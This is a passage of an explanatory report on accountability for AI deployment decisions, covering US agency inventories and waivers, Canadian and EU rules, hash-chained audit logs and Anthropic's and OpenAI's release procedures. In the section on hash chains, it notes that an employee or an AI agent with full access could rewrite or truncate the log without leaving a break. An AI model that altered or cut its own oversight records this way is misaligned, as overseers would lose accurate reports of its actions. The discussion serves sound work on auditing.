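Relabelling a use as not high-impact is also much easier than getting a waiver. An official can relabel a use with a written notice, but a waiver requires the Chief AI Officer's personal decision, a risk assessment, a report to OMB and a new certification every year. This may help explain why FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The Department of Energy had one, which excused a tool at the Los Alamos laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned from independent review. The department had already classed the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver. The lack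 of waivers could also mean that most agencies complied, but the gaps at NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency make that less likely.

A reviewer should therefore check how a use was classified before looking for a signature, because whoever decided that the use was not high-impact also decided that nobody had to accept its risk. The memorandum requires agencies to publish a summary and justification of each such decision and of each waiver, but OMB's later reporting guidance sets out a process and a publication date only for the waivers.

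### What changed after April

Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had generally filled in the safeguard fields for its more than fifty high-impact uses, which were at various stages, but several other changes were harder to explain.

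Customs and Border Protection, which is part of the department, downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and erased the answers about safeguards that it had published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said the decision that most needed explaining had been explained the least. The department did give a reason for downgrading a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud, saying that officers use it only as an advanced search function. Because the department stated its reason, outsiders can dispute it.

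Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a tool that captures and analyses licence plates back to pilot status, again without giving a reason. The department had reported that the tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE removed its answers about the tool's safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress". It is hard to see how a system that had been running for about ten months became a pilot of limited duration, or how passing drivers could opt out of it.

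ICE also listed a translation tool used in immigration interviews as deployed since June 2025. The January inventory had listed this high-impact tool as pre-deployment, so the public record was wrong for about a year. ICE retired the "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate from one to five how likely a person was to abscond. Wirtschafter could only guess that the score had not helped as the agency intended.

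The update did move one use in the other direction, raising a Transportation Security Administration screening tool to high-impact. The department described the tool's safeguards but stated that an appeal process was not applicable. Bowman disagreed, because the tool could lead to someone being detained or refused travel. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

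The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) encouraged agencies to use the high-impact label less often. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes an August memo in which OPM advised that several common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. One of them is evaluating applicants, even though OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes screening before employment.

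OPM reasoned that the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the work, because the official's own review then justifies the decision. This is a fair reading of the definition as long as officials do review the data independently. However, an official with 300 applications and an AI summary of each may not, and the safeguards that could reveal this, such as monitoring and assessing the operators, are among those that no longer apply. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions overall but called the advice on evaluating applicants the "most striking example" of the problem. An AI recommendation about a candidate will probably strongly influence who gets the job.

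The Small Business Administration (SBA) shows what can happen when the governing bodies aren't in place. It published its first AI inventory in March 2026, two months late, and had identified no high-impact uses. In May, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report from Congress's auditing body, found that the agency had not consistently disclosed its AI uses. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) then covered the findings of the agency's inspector general: the SBA had not convened its AI governance board, had no process for identifying high-impact uses, and had omitted from its inventory a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans.

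The inspector general believed the fraud pilot was high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, though they accepted that the model could flag loans as fraudulent. OMB's list seems to support the inspector general's view, since it includes both applications for loans and the detection of fraud against government services. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

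### Canada raises the approver's rank with the risk

Canada's rules start from something close to Friedler's question. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, applies to any technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement in an administrative decision about a client, even if an official makes the final choice. In a 2024 presentation, *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the secretariat confirmed that the directive covers systems that only present relevant information to the person deciding. NoteAssist's drafts would probably fall outside the directive because a visit summary is not an administrative decision, but a tool that ranked applicants for a public service job would be covered.

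The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the questionnaire departments use to work out how much oversight a system needs. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The percentage of risk points a system receives determines its impact level, from Level I (up to 25%) to Level IV (above 75%). If a department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, it may deduct 15% from the system's risk score.

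In the 2023 version of the directive, systems at Levels I and II needed no specific approval to operate. Level III systems needed approval from the deputy head, the most senior civil servant in the department, and Level IV systems needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. From Level II upwards, at least one qualified expert also had to review the system, and the department had to publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme was responsible for completing the assessment, so even lower-risk systems had an official who answered for them.

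A published scoring formula is easier to check than an official's view of what counts as a principal basis, but the score can still determine whether a senior official has to decide. For example, a system with 95 risk points scores 56%, which puts it at Level III. If the department takes the deduction, the score falls to about 48% and the system drops to Level II, where the 2023 rules do not require the deputy head's approval. Under the instructions, departments that do not know an answer should also choose the lowest-scoring option, so not knowing the answer to a question about risk lowers the score when it should lead to more scrutiny.

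The secretariat tried to close some of these gaps in its fourth review, which began in 2024. It proposed that the assistant deputy minister approve every Level I and II system and every completed assessment. A summary of how the system met the directive would also be due before launch, signed by the same official.

The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records that the amended directive was published on 24 June 2025 with stronger "senior-level accountability". The current instructions for the questionnaire require departments to approve their assessments as well as review and update them, so at least that proposal was adopted. They also refer to a second reporting duty that was not in the 2023 text, which suggests that the government adopted some version of the summary. In its short account of the changes, the government does not say whether Level I and II systems now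 need their own approval.

The public can learn more about who is answerable in Canada than in the United States. Departments are asked to name the responsible assistant deputy minister in the questionnaire, and they must publish the final results. Under the 2023 directive, both individuals and institutions could also face consequences if a department did not comply. But OMB is more exact about what the signer must have in front of them. Canada's directive requires the assessment and the expert review before launch but does not specify that the reviewer's objections must reach the deputy head.

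### Owners in Australia and approvers of weapons

Version 2.0 of Australia's policy on government use of AI relies on accountable owners for use cases and a register of those uses, with deadlines in 2026. An owner answers for a system while it runs, which helps if something goes wrong after the original approver has left. But an owner's name in a register does not show that anyone decided the system was safe enough to deploy, so a reviewer would also want to see an approval.

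M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. For weapons, OMB refers agencies to Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version of that directive required approval from much more senior officials than OMB does for civilian AI. Unless an autonomous weapon fell under a listed exemption, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve it before formal development and again before the armed forces could field it. The first approval came early enough that a refusal would waste relatively little work. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense could waive the senior reviews but not the legal review.

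The table compares the approvals in the US memorandum with those at the two highest levels of Canada's 2023 directive.

| Decision | Who signs or approves | What they must have seen | What the agency publishes | Without the approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: deploy a high-impact use | The official accepting the risk, at the lowest appropriate level | The independent reviewer's comments, as part of the impact assessment | Answers to nine questions about safeguards, without the signer's name | The agency must discontinue the use |
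| US: waive a safeguard | The Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate the decision | A risk assessment of that system in its context | A summary and justification | The safeguard still applies |
| US: run an exempt pilot | The Chief AI Officer | No set documents | An inventory entry marked as a pilot | The safeguards apply in full |
| Canada: launch a Level III or IV system | The deputy head at Level III, the Treasury Board at Level IV | No set documents, though the assessment and expert review must come before launch | The assessment results, and the expert review or a summary | The system may not go into production |

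## The case for a record that lets outsiders reconstruct the decision

NASA's statement about its one high-impact use of AI contradicted its own inventory, and outsiders could not tell which was right. To find out, they would have needed records made at the time that showed when the review ended, who accepted the risk and what was running that day.

Ojewale and colleagues want organisations that use language models to keep a trail of this kind. A named approver is not much help without one. Suppose a bank's head of model risk approves an assistant in January and a customer gets bad advice from it in April. The approver can explain the January decision honestly and in full without knowing whether the assistant had changed by April. If an engineer changed it in between, the board may be questioning the wrong person.

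A record can also capture decisions that nobody recognised as decisions. A rule that every consequential decision must have an owner works only if somebody notices that a decision is consequential, and an engineer who rewords a prompt may not. If software logs every prompt change, a reviewer can still judge later whether that change needed approval.

Most organisations already keep some records, but these tend to be incomplete. A model card, the short description that often accompanies a published model, covers one release at one moment. The tracking software that engineers use stores settings and test scores in detail but often leaves out who approved a change, on what conditions and why. Ojewale and colleagues propose a single log that holds both the technical details and the record of approvals.

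### Capture, store and use

Their design has a layer for capturing events, a layer for storing them and a layer for using them.

Capture relies on *emitters*, small pieces of software attached to the tools that engineers already use. An emitter writes an entry when a training run ends, a new version goes live, someone changes the prompt or a safety filter blocks an answer. Software cannot work out why a committee agreed to a launch, so people write three further types of entry:

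- An approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset, the deployment of a version or a wider rollout.
- A risk waiver permits a departure from a standard safeguard, within limits of time or scope.
- An attestation is a statement that something is true, for example that a licence allows the intended use or that an evaluation is complete.

Each of these entries lists the owner, reasons and limits, and cites supporting documents such as test reports. Keeping attestations separate from approvals is useful because someone who attests that the bank may lawfully use a dataset is vouching for a fact and may have no power to approve anything. If the fact turns out to be false, investigators can distinguish the person who got it wrong from the approver who relied on it.

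The store is append-only, meaning people and programs can add entries but are not supposed to change old ones. Every entry has the same core fields: an identifier, the time, the system and actor that produced it, the type of event, the identifiers of the model, dataset and deployment concerned, free-form details, and two codes that link it to the previous entry. Entries can also include a signature.

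Because human and machine entries share these identifiers, a reviewer can filter a log of millions of entries down to the few that concern one assistant and put them in order, which is the main function of the use layer. Auditors can also compare two releases, check that nobody has altered the log, and export part of it for a regulator. The organisation can log those exports too, to record who looked at what.

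Few vendors will hand a customer their full training records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the vendor publish a signed reference to an entry in its own log, along with a few non-sensitive fields such as the model version. An auditor could then confirm that the customer's records and the vendor's refer to the same model without reading the vendor's files.

Industries could add rules to this common core. As an illustration, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a high-risk system might need an in-scope approval before any entry that reports a completed deployment. A reviewer or a program could then search the log for deployments with no earlier matching approval, which a policy document does not make possible.

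### A mortgage assistant outgrows its approval

One of the paper's two scenarios concerns BankGPT, an assistant that answers mortgage questions for a retail bank's customers. It explains products, estimates what people can afford and directs them to staff, while human loan officers still decide who gets a loan. The bank adapts a model from an outside provider using old customer service transcripts and releases it to a subset of web and mobile users. Months later, a loan officer passes on a customer's complaint. The customer had followed the assistant's guidance, but the bank's underwriters said the mortgage it recommended was unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile.

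The scenario has no dates or version numbers. The log below, including the people, the limits and the customer's circumstances, is invented to show how a reviewer would use one.

| Entry | Date in 2026 | Type of event | Content | Did an approval cover the running system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 January | Attestation | The data lead states that the bank may use its transcripts for training | Nothing was running |
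| 2 | 19 January | Risk waiver | The head of model risk lets a pilot start before tests on customers with irregular incomes are complete, for at most 5% of customers, until 31 March | Nothing was running |
| 3 | 20 January | Approval | The head of model risk approves version 1.3 with prompt 7 for 5% of customers until 31 March | Nothing was running |
| 4 | 26 January | Deployment completed | Release software puts version 1.3 with prompt 7 live for 5% of customers | Yes |
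| 5 | 24 February | Configuration changed | An engineer installs prompt 8, which tells the assistant to recommend one product instead of listing several | No, because the approval was for prompt 7 |
| 6 | 16 March | Rollout changed | A product manager raises the share of customers from 5% to 100% | No, because of the prompt and because 95% of customers were outside the scope |
| None | 1 April | None | None | No, and the approval and the waiver had also expired |
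| 7 | 8 October | Incident opened | The compliance team logs a complaint from a self-employed customer about advice given on 20 April | No |

The bank ran a properly approved system for 29 days, then one that nobody with authority had approved. It learned this only when a customer complained in October. The model was version 1.3 throughout, so a list of approved models would not have revealed the problem.

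The log has no entry for the approval's expiry because nothing happened that day. To work out whether the system was approved on each date, a reviewer has to compare what was running with the approvals then in force. The result also depends on how carefully the approver wrote the scope. If entry 3 had covered "version 1.3" without mentioning a prompt, the engineer could fairly have said that it covered the edit on 24 February, and the first clear breach would have come on 16 March.

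The waiver also stopped covering the missing tests that day, because the head of model risk had accepted the gap on the understanding that few customers would be exposed to it. Self-employed people often have irregular incomes, so the customer who complained may belong to the group that the bank had not finished testing.

Taken literally, the example rule would not have caught any of this, because it requires an approval before a completed deployment, and entry 4 has one. In the paper's scheme, the prompt edit and the wider rollout are different types of event from a deployment. Approvals are evidently meant to cover such changes, since the paper lists expanding a rollout as one of their uses, but a bank that automated the rule would also have to apply it to configuration and rollout changes. A program that did so could have raised an alarm on 24 February.

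The board can use this log to ask the engineer and the product manager whether they knew about the limits, and to ask the head of model risk whether anybody was checking those limits. Without the log, all three might remember a pilot that went well and gradually grew.

### How one altered entry breaks the chain

Someone at the bank might want to alter this history before an auditor sees it. Ojewale and colleagues expose such changes with digital fingerprints called hashes, and the linked entries form a hash chain. A hash function turns text of any length into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, but changing "5%" to "100%" gives a completely different one. Their library uses SHA-256, a standard hash function whose codes are usually written as 64 characters.

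The hash of each entry covers the entry's contents and the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the content of entry *n*, *h*ₙ is its hash, and ‖ joins the two pieces of text. The first entry has no predecessor, so the library uses the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash.

Suppose the hash of entry 3, the approval, begins with 7c1f. Entry 4 stores 7c1f as its previous hash, and its own hash, b208, depends on it. Entry 5 stores b208, and so on.

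Suppose someone edits entry 3 to show the assistant approved for 100% of customers. An auditor's software recomputes the hash from the new text and gets e530, which doesn't match the stored 7c1f. The forger can replace the stored hash with e530, but entry 4 still records 7c1f as the hash of entry 3, so the two entries no longer match. Correcting entry 4 changes its own hash and breaks the link to entry 5. A forger who can change only one entry, or a few in the middle, will always leave a break, and the library reports where the first break is.

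### What a valid chain can hide

The owner of the log can change an entry without leaving a break in the hash chain. The hash formula contains no secret, so an employee with full control of the file, or an AI agent with the same access, could change entry 3 and recompute every hash from there to entry 7 in well under a second. The auditor would find an unbroken chain in which the head of model risk had approved a full rollout from the start.

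Cutting off the end of the log takes even less work. If the bank deletes entries 5, 6 and 7, the other four still link correctly. They show an attestation, a waiver, an approval and a launch that kept to its terms. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor who replays the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the log, but this is true only if the auditor already knows where the log should end.

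A log can also lose its latest entries by accident. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested software that allows or refuses each action an AI agent wants to take and logs every decision in a hash chain. In a deliberately weakened version, the database reported an entry as saved before writing it to disk. Shaw crashed the database in five runs, and the log lost seven decisions that the software had already sent out. Every chain still passed verification. In Shaw's example, an agent has just issued a $450 refund, but the record of who allowed it is lost and the chain is one entry shorter.

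Someone outside the organisation can detect tampering if they hold a recent hash. If the bank sends the hash of entry 6 to its auditor on 16 March, a rewritten history will produce a different hash for entry 6, and a log cut back to four entries will have no entry 6. The hash doesn't disclose the log's contents, so the bank reveals no trade secrets or customer data.

This protects the log only up to the latest hash held outside the organisation. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026), a study of software that records what AI coding agents may do, tested this on a log of 600 entries, with an auditor holding the hash for the first 400. The auditor's copy exposed the deletion when Zhou cut the log to 350 entries, but nothing revealed it when Zhou cut the log to 550. In the bank's case, the auditor could prove that the rollout took place, but the bank could still delete the complaint. Zhou's tool prepares hashes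 for an outside holder but doesn't send them, so an organisation that only installs it has no protection against a shortened log.

Older work on secure logs mostly focused on intruders. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey assume that the logging machine is honest until an attacker captures it. They design a log in which the attacker cannot secretly alter earlier entries. They concede that cryptography can only reveal deletion, not prevent it. Preventing it requires a physical medium, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

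When a log is used for accountability, the person suspected of tampering is more often its owner than an outsider. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach treat the organisation that keeps the log as untrusted. They point out that a dishonest owner could keep two versions, show one to each of two auditors, and pass both checks. The auditors therefore have to compare the hashes they receive, or the owner has to publish a single hash where everyone can see it. At least one auditor must be incorruptible, and someone must examine the log for tampering to be detected.

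Recent work on AI agents supports the same conclusion. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' actions, concedes that an outside copy is the only defence against a full rewrite of the log by someone with privileged access. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that an append-only log run by the organisation it monitors still requires outsiders to trust that organisation. Ojewale and colleagues mention depositing hashes with an outside timestamping service as an option for strengthening the log, but this seems closer to a requirement for a record meant to convince outsiders.

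### Missing events and false reasons

An outside hash protects only the entries the bank recorded. If the engineer had installed prompt 8 through an administration page that had no emitter to log the change, the log would have no entry 5, and checking the chain could not reveal the omission.

One way to reduce this risk is to let an agent act only after the decision has been logged. In its normal form, Shaw's software writes each decision to the log before sending it to the agent, and if it cannot write, it sends an error instead. An agent with the strict setting does nothing when it receives that error. Shaw ran this version 70 times while crashing, freezing and disconnecting its components in 13 different ways. Across 155,946 requests, every decision that reached an agent was in the log.

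The safeguard slowed decisions. Writing to the log took about 45% of the server's time per decision when the system was lightly loaded, and on Shaw's laptop one customer organisation could get about 58 decisions a second before delays grew too long. A busy agent might reach that limit, but a bank that changes its assistant a few times a week would not notice the delay. Its release software could easily block the installation of a prompt until the log contained a matching entry, though the bank would still have to close off other ways of making the change.

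Even then, an "allowed" entry does not show that the action was carried out. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests received no answer although the log contained a decision for each, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the agent had stopped waiting. Similarly, an approval in the bank's log does not prove that a launch followed, so the reviewer also needs the deployment entry.

Outsiders can sometimes find missing entries by comparing the log with records that someone else keeps. Shaw discovered the seven lost decisions because the test programs kept their own list of what they had received. At the bank, the outside provider of the underlying model might have daily request counts. If traffic rose roughly twentyfold on 16 March and the bank's log contained no change in rollout, an investigator would know something was missing.

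False entries are harder to find, because hashing shows only whether an entry has changed since it was written. If the head of model risk had falsely written in January that the tests on irregular incomes were complete, the hash chain would still be intact. The references attached to a decision help, because a reviewer can ask for the test report and see whether it exists. They are less useful for detecting a false motive. An approver may write that customers need faster answers when the real reason is a promise made to investors, and the log may contain nothing that contradicts this.

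The name in an approval can also be false. In the library that Ojewale and colleagues built, the user enters the decision's owner through a command-line tool, and the entry contains hashes but no signature, so someone could enter a colleague's name. The full design allows for digital signatures, which would tie an entry to whoever holds a particular signing key. An organisation that wants to rely on its approvals should probably use these signatures.

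A signed record can still be inconsistent or ambiguous. Zhou found five ways in which a validly signed receipt could contradict the log entry it referred to and still pass the software's checks, because the checks did not compare the relevant fields. Adding those comparisons fixed the problem. A separate problem arose before anything was signed or hashed, when one component joined the parts of an agent's command with spaces. A command to delete one file called "old notes" and a command to delete two files, "old" and "notes", could then produce identical records that no later check could tell apart.

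### From sequence to cause

An audit trail cannot establish causes, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. The bank's log makes prompt 8 an obvious candidate for the cause, since it included an instruction to recommend a single product and a customer then complained about a recommendation. But the model might have given the same advice with prompt 7, or the customer might have misstated their income.

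The log makes it possible to test these explanations. If the bank kept both prompts, engineers could run the customer's questions through version 1.3 many times with each prompt and compare the answers. But they would need the questions, which the log may not contain. To protect privacy, the library stores hashes of questions and answers, with at most a short preview. A hash can confirm that a saved copy of a conversation is genuine, but nobody can recover the conversation from it. The log is therefore meant to point to fuller records held under stricter access controls.

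Privacy also conflicts with the principle that nobody deletes anything. *aiAuthZ* partly resolves this conflict by having its hashes cover a digest of each sensitive text rather than the text itself, so the organisation can erase the text after a set period and the chain will still verify. An auditor can then see that a decision took place and what the outcome was, but not the personal details. Ojewale and colleagues also warn that organisations should not use audit logs as an excuse to monitor workers or users.

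There is little evidence that any of this works in practice. The library is a proof of concept that implements part of the design, and it shows that an engineer can attach logging to common training and web software with a few lines of code. BankGPT and NoteAssist are invented cases, and the paper reports no trial in a working bank or hospital. It recommends field experiments to test whether having a trail changes how people behave. Busy managers might also type "approved as discussed" every time instead of writing reasons that a later reader could use.

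### What the EU AI Act will require in a log

European law will soon make part of such a trail compulsory. *Article 12* of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system may become dangerous or undergo a substantial modification, and support monitoring by the provider, which develops or sells the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

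Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Both require a period that suits the system's purpose, so six months may be too short for some systems, and both allow other laws to change the period.

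None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and a year later for AI covered by product safety laws, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
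| AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already in use on the relevant date will generally come under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A bank that launches an assistant in November 2027 may therefore have to show that none of its later changes was significant, which would be difficult without a record of them.

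BankGPT might not count as high-risk. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the Annex III uses, but the bank could argue that its assistant only explains products and gives rough estimates, while loan officers assess the customer.

If the rules did apply, they would cover only part of the bank's log. Emitters wrote entries 4, 5 and 6, which record the launch, the new prompt and the wider rollout, and these seem to be the kinds of events Article 12 is meant to cover. People wrote the first three entries. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) do not require a log to contain an approval, a waiver or an attestation, or to identify who decided to deploy. A regulator with only the automatic entries could see that the bank changed its prompt in February and extended the assistant to everyone in March, but not that either step exceeded what the head of model risk had allowed.

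Article 12 requires the log to identify people in only one case: for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it must identify those who verified the results. These people check individual matches and may have had no part in deciding to use the system. Article 26(2) also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but overseeing a system in use is a different job from approving it.

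*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors will not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercises. This reading fits Article 12's aim of identifying risks. But Article 12 requires a record of events that a system can log automatically, and a provider could plausibly read it as requiring nothing more.

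The six-month minimum retention period could also be too short. The complaint about BankGPT reached the compliance team on 8 October, more than six months after the prompt edit and the rollout. After a similar delay, a hospital that kept its logs for exactly six months might still have entries from the day of the harm, but not the earlier ones that showed how the system had changed. Banks may be better placed, because Article 26(6) requires them to keep their logs with the documentation they must already keep under financial services law. The duty in both articles covers only logs that the system generates automatically, so it would not require the bank to keep the approval of 20 January.

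## The case for company procedures and committees

The bank's log was useful because someone had already decided that the head of model risk could approve the assistant. Logging software cannot decide who may approve a system, what they must read first or who may overrule them. Organisations settle these matters in advance with standing procedures.

The largest AI companies have written such procedures for their most capable models. These procedures focus on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and give most of the important powers to offices and committees instead of named people.

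### What a committee can do that one signatory cannot

Few people could judge alone whether a frontier model should be released. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its staff had to work out whether the model could break into well-defended operating systems, whether users could trick it into helping with attacks, and whether it would stay within limits on its actions. Specialists in each of these areas will notice gaps that the others miss. A lone approver has to rely on specialists anyway, and a committee gives those specialists a defined role and puts their recommendation on file.

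Procedures also survive staff turnover, which Bovens blamed for "orphaned decisions". If an approver leaves a month after the launch, a successor takes over the office's duties and files.

The argument that committees and procedures protect against pressure is less certain. An executive who wants an early launch can pressure or replace a single signatory, whereas with a committee they have to persuade several people or openly overrule them. Rules written before the launch also help, because a safety lead who can point to an unfinished test required by policy is less exposed than one with only a personal objection. But this protection depends on who appoints the committee and whether the executive needs its agreement.

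A procedure can also fix in advance what happens when nobody is sure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule introduced after the Hugging Face break-in, in which suspicious traffic had led to no decision for about two months. If monitoring software now detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. However, because the rule is addressed to three teams, it still leaves open which person pauses the activity.

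Published procedures also give outsiders a standard to measure a company against. In the update log for its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) records that a review in 2024 found one set of evaluations had finished three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company considered the added risk minimal. If it had promised only to test "regularly", nobody could have identified a three-day delay. Anthropic then extended the testing interval from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed testing. That may have been sensible, but the company was relaxing a deadline it had itself missed.

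### Anthropic's route to an approval

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and centres on a Risk Report. The report covers what the company's models can do, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify that risk. Experts inside the company draft it. Other staff check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments.

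The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. Together they make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting development or deployment plans. The policy does not provide for a disagreement between them, so it is unclear whether the officer can veto a decision or only co-sign it. A chief executive would normally have more power.

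After the chief executive and the officer approve the report, they must promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that appoints some of its directors. The board and the Trust also receive the decision and the internal comments, so they can check whether the approvers dealt with the staff's objections. But they usually learn of the decision after the approvers have made it.

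Approving a Risk Report differs from approving a release. Anthropic publishes the reports every three to six months, not with each new model. If it releases a model between reports that is significantly more capable than any it has analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. The policy's steps for drafting, criticism and joint approval apply to Risk Reports but not to these shorter analyses. The Responsible Scaling Officer has a separate duty to approve relevant deployment decisions. To find out who approved a particular model, a reviewer would need the officer's record of that approval, which Anthropic does not promise to publish.

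One commitment goes further than most by requiring each Risk Report to review any decisions to use certain powerful models inside the company made since the previous report. The report must explain how staff made those decisions and whether they still look reasonable in light of new information. A scheduled review like this could catch some reckless decisions that happened to end well, although here the company is reviewing itself.

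### When the board, the Trust or an outsider must be involved

The board and the Trust must explicitly approve a Risk Report if a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This argument says that a release adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same risk. Any company in a race can make that argument, which is a good reason to require approval from people further from the race.

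But someone must first decide whether the argument plays a major role, and Anthropic leaves judgement calls about interpreting the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer, one of the two people who would otherwise approve the report, may therefore decide whether the board has to approve it. The high-impact label creates a similar weakness at US agencies.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a report covers a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model crosses this demanding threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research seems to have roughly doubled the pace of progress. The condition on missing information is less open to a convenient interpretation, because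 the chief executive, the officer, the board and the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted.

Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review itself, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their criticism will therefore usually arrive after the chief executive and the officer have approved the report. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing these reviews before the board and the Trust begin theirs.

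Employees provide another check, since at least 200 of them receive the complete report and are well placed to notice if the public version misleads. Before July, all staff with regular clearance received it. Anyone who suspects a breach of the policy can report it anonymously to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedural commitments, but not whether its judgements were sound.

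Anthropic changes the policy often, and issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic has since withdrawn that commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It now promises to delay in two situations that depend on what its competitors are doing, and says it remains free to pause in others.

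Anthropic may be right about the race, but a release that would have violated the 2023 policy could comply with the current one. The claim "we followed our policy" therefore means little unless the record shows which version was in force when the release happened.

### OpenAI separates the advice from the decision

At OpenAI, a committee advises the executive who makes the decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers deployments that could plausibly bring dangerous new abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. It applies to new models and to significant changes in how an existing model is deployed. For example, letting customers train a model further can trigger a new assessment. When it is unclear whether the framework applies, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, decides.

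An assessment runs as follows:

1. Staff test the model and send the group a Capabilities Report.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or needs deeper testing.
3. If it has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report, which sets out how severe harm could come about, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains.
4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or different conditions.
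5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, accepts the remaining risk and decides whether to deploy.

The group has no veto. OpenAI specifies that leadership can decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster" a launch. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and decides whether to renew members' one-year terms. An executive in a hurry does not need the group's agreement, and members who keep recommending delay may reasonably wonder whether they will be reappointed. These rules weaken the claim that committees resist pressure better than individuals do.

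OpenAI commits to documenting the reports the group receives, its decision and its reasons. Employees can request a summary of the test results and recommendations, so they could find out if the chief executive rejected the group's advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require the chief executive to answer the advice in writing, but the framework does not.

The board has more power than the group. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. This is stop authority, but the framework does not require the committee's approval before release, so the board has to learn of a problem in time to act. An older OpenAI announcement, *Update on safety and security practices*, named the committee's four members, including its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Outsiders could therefore identify the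 overseers, but the framework gives only the job title of the person who decides.

In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new laws on frontier AI. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the earlier framework was still the foundation of its approach. The new document does add one useful record, a written justification for accepting the risk that includes foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. Suppose OpenAI accepts a model's hacking ability because only vetted testers can use it. If the file records that reason, a manager who later opens the model to everyone cannot claim that the original approval covered wider access.

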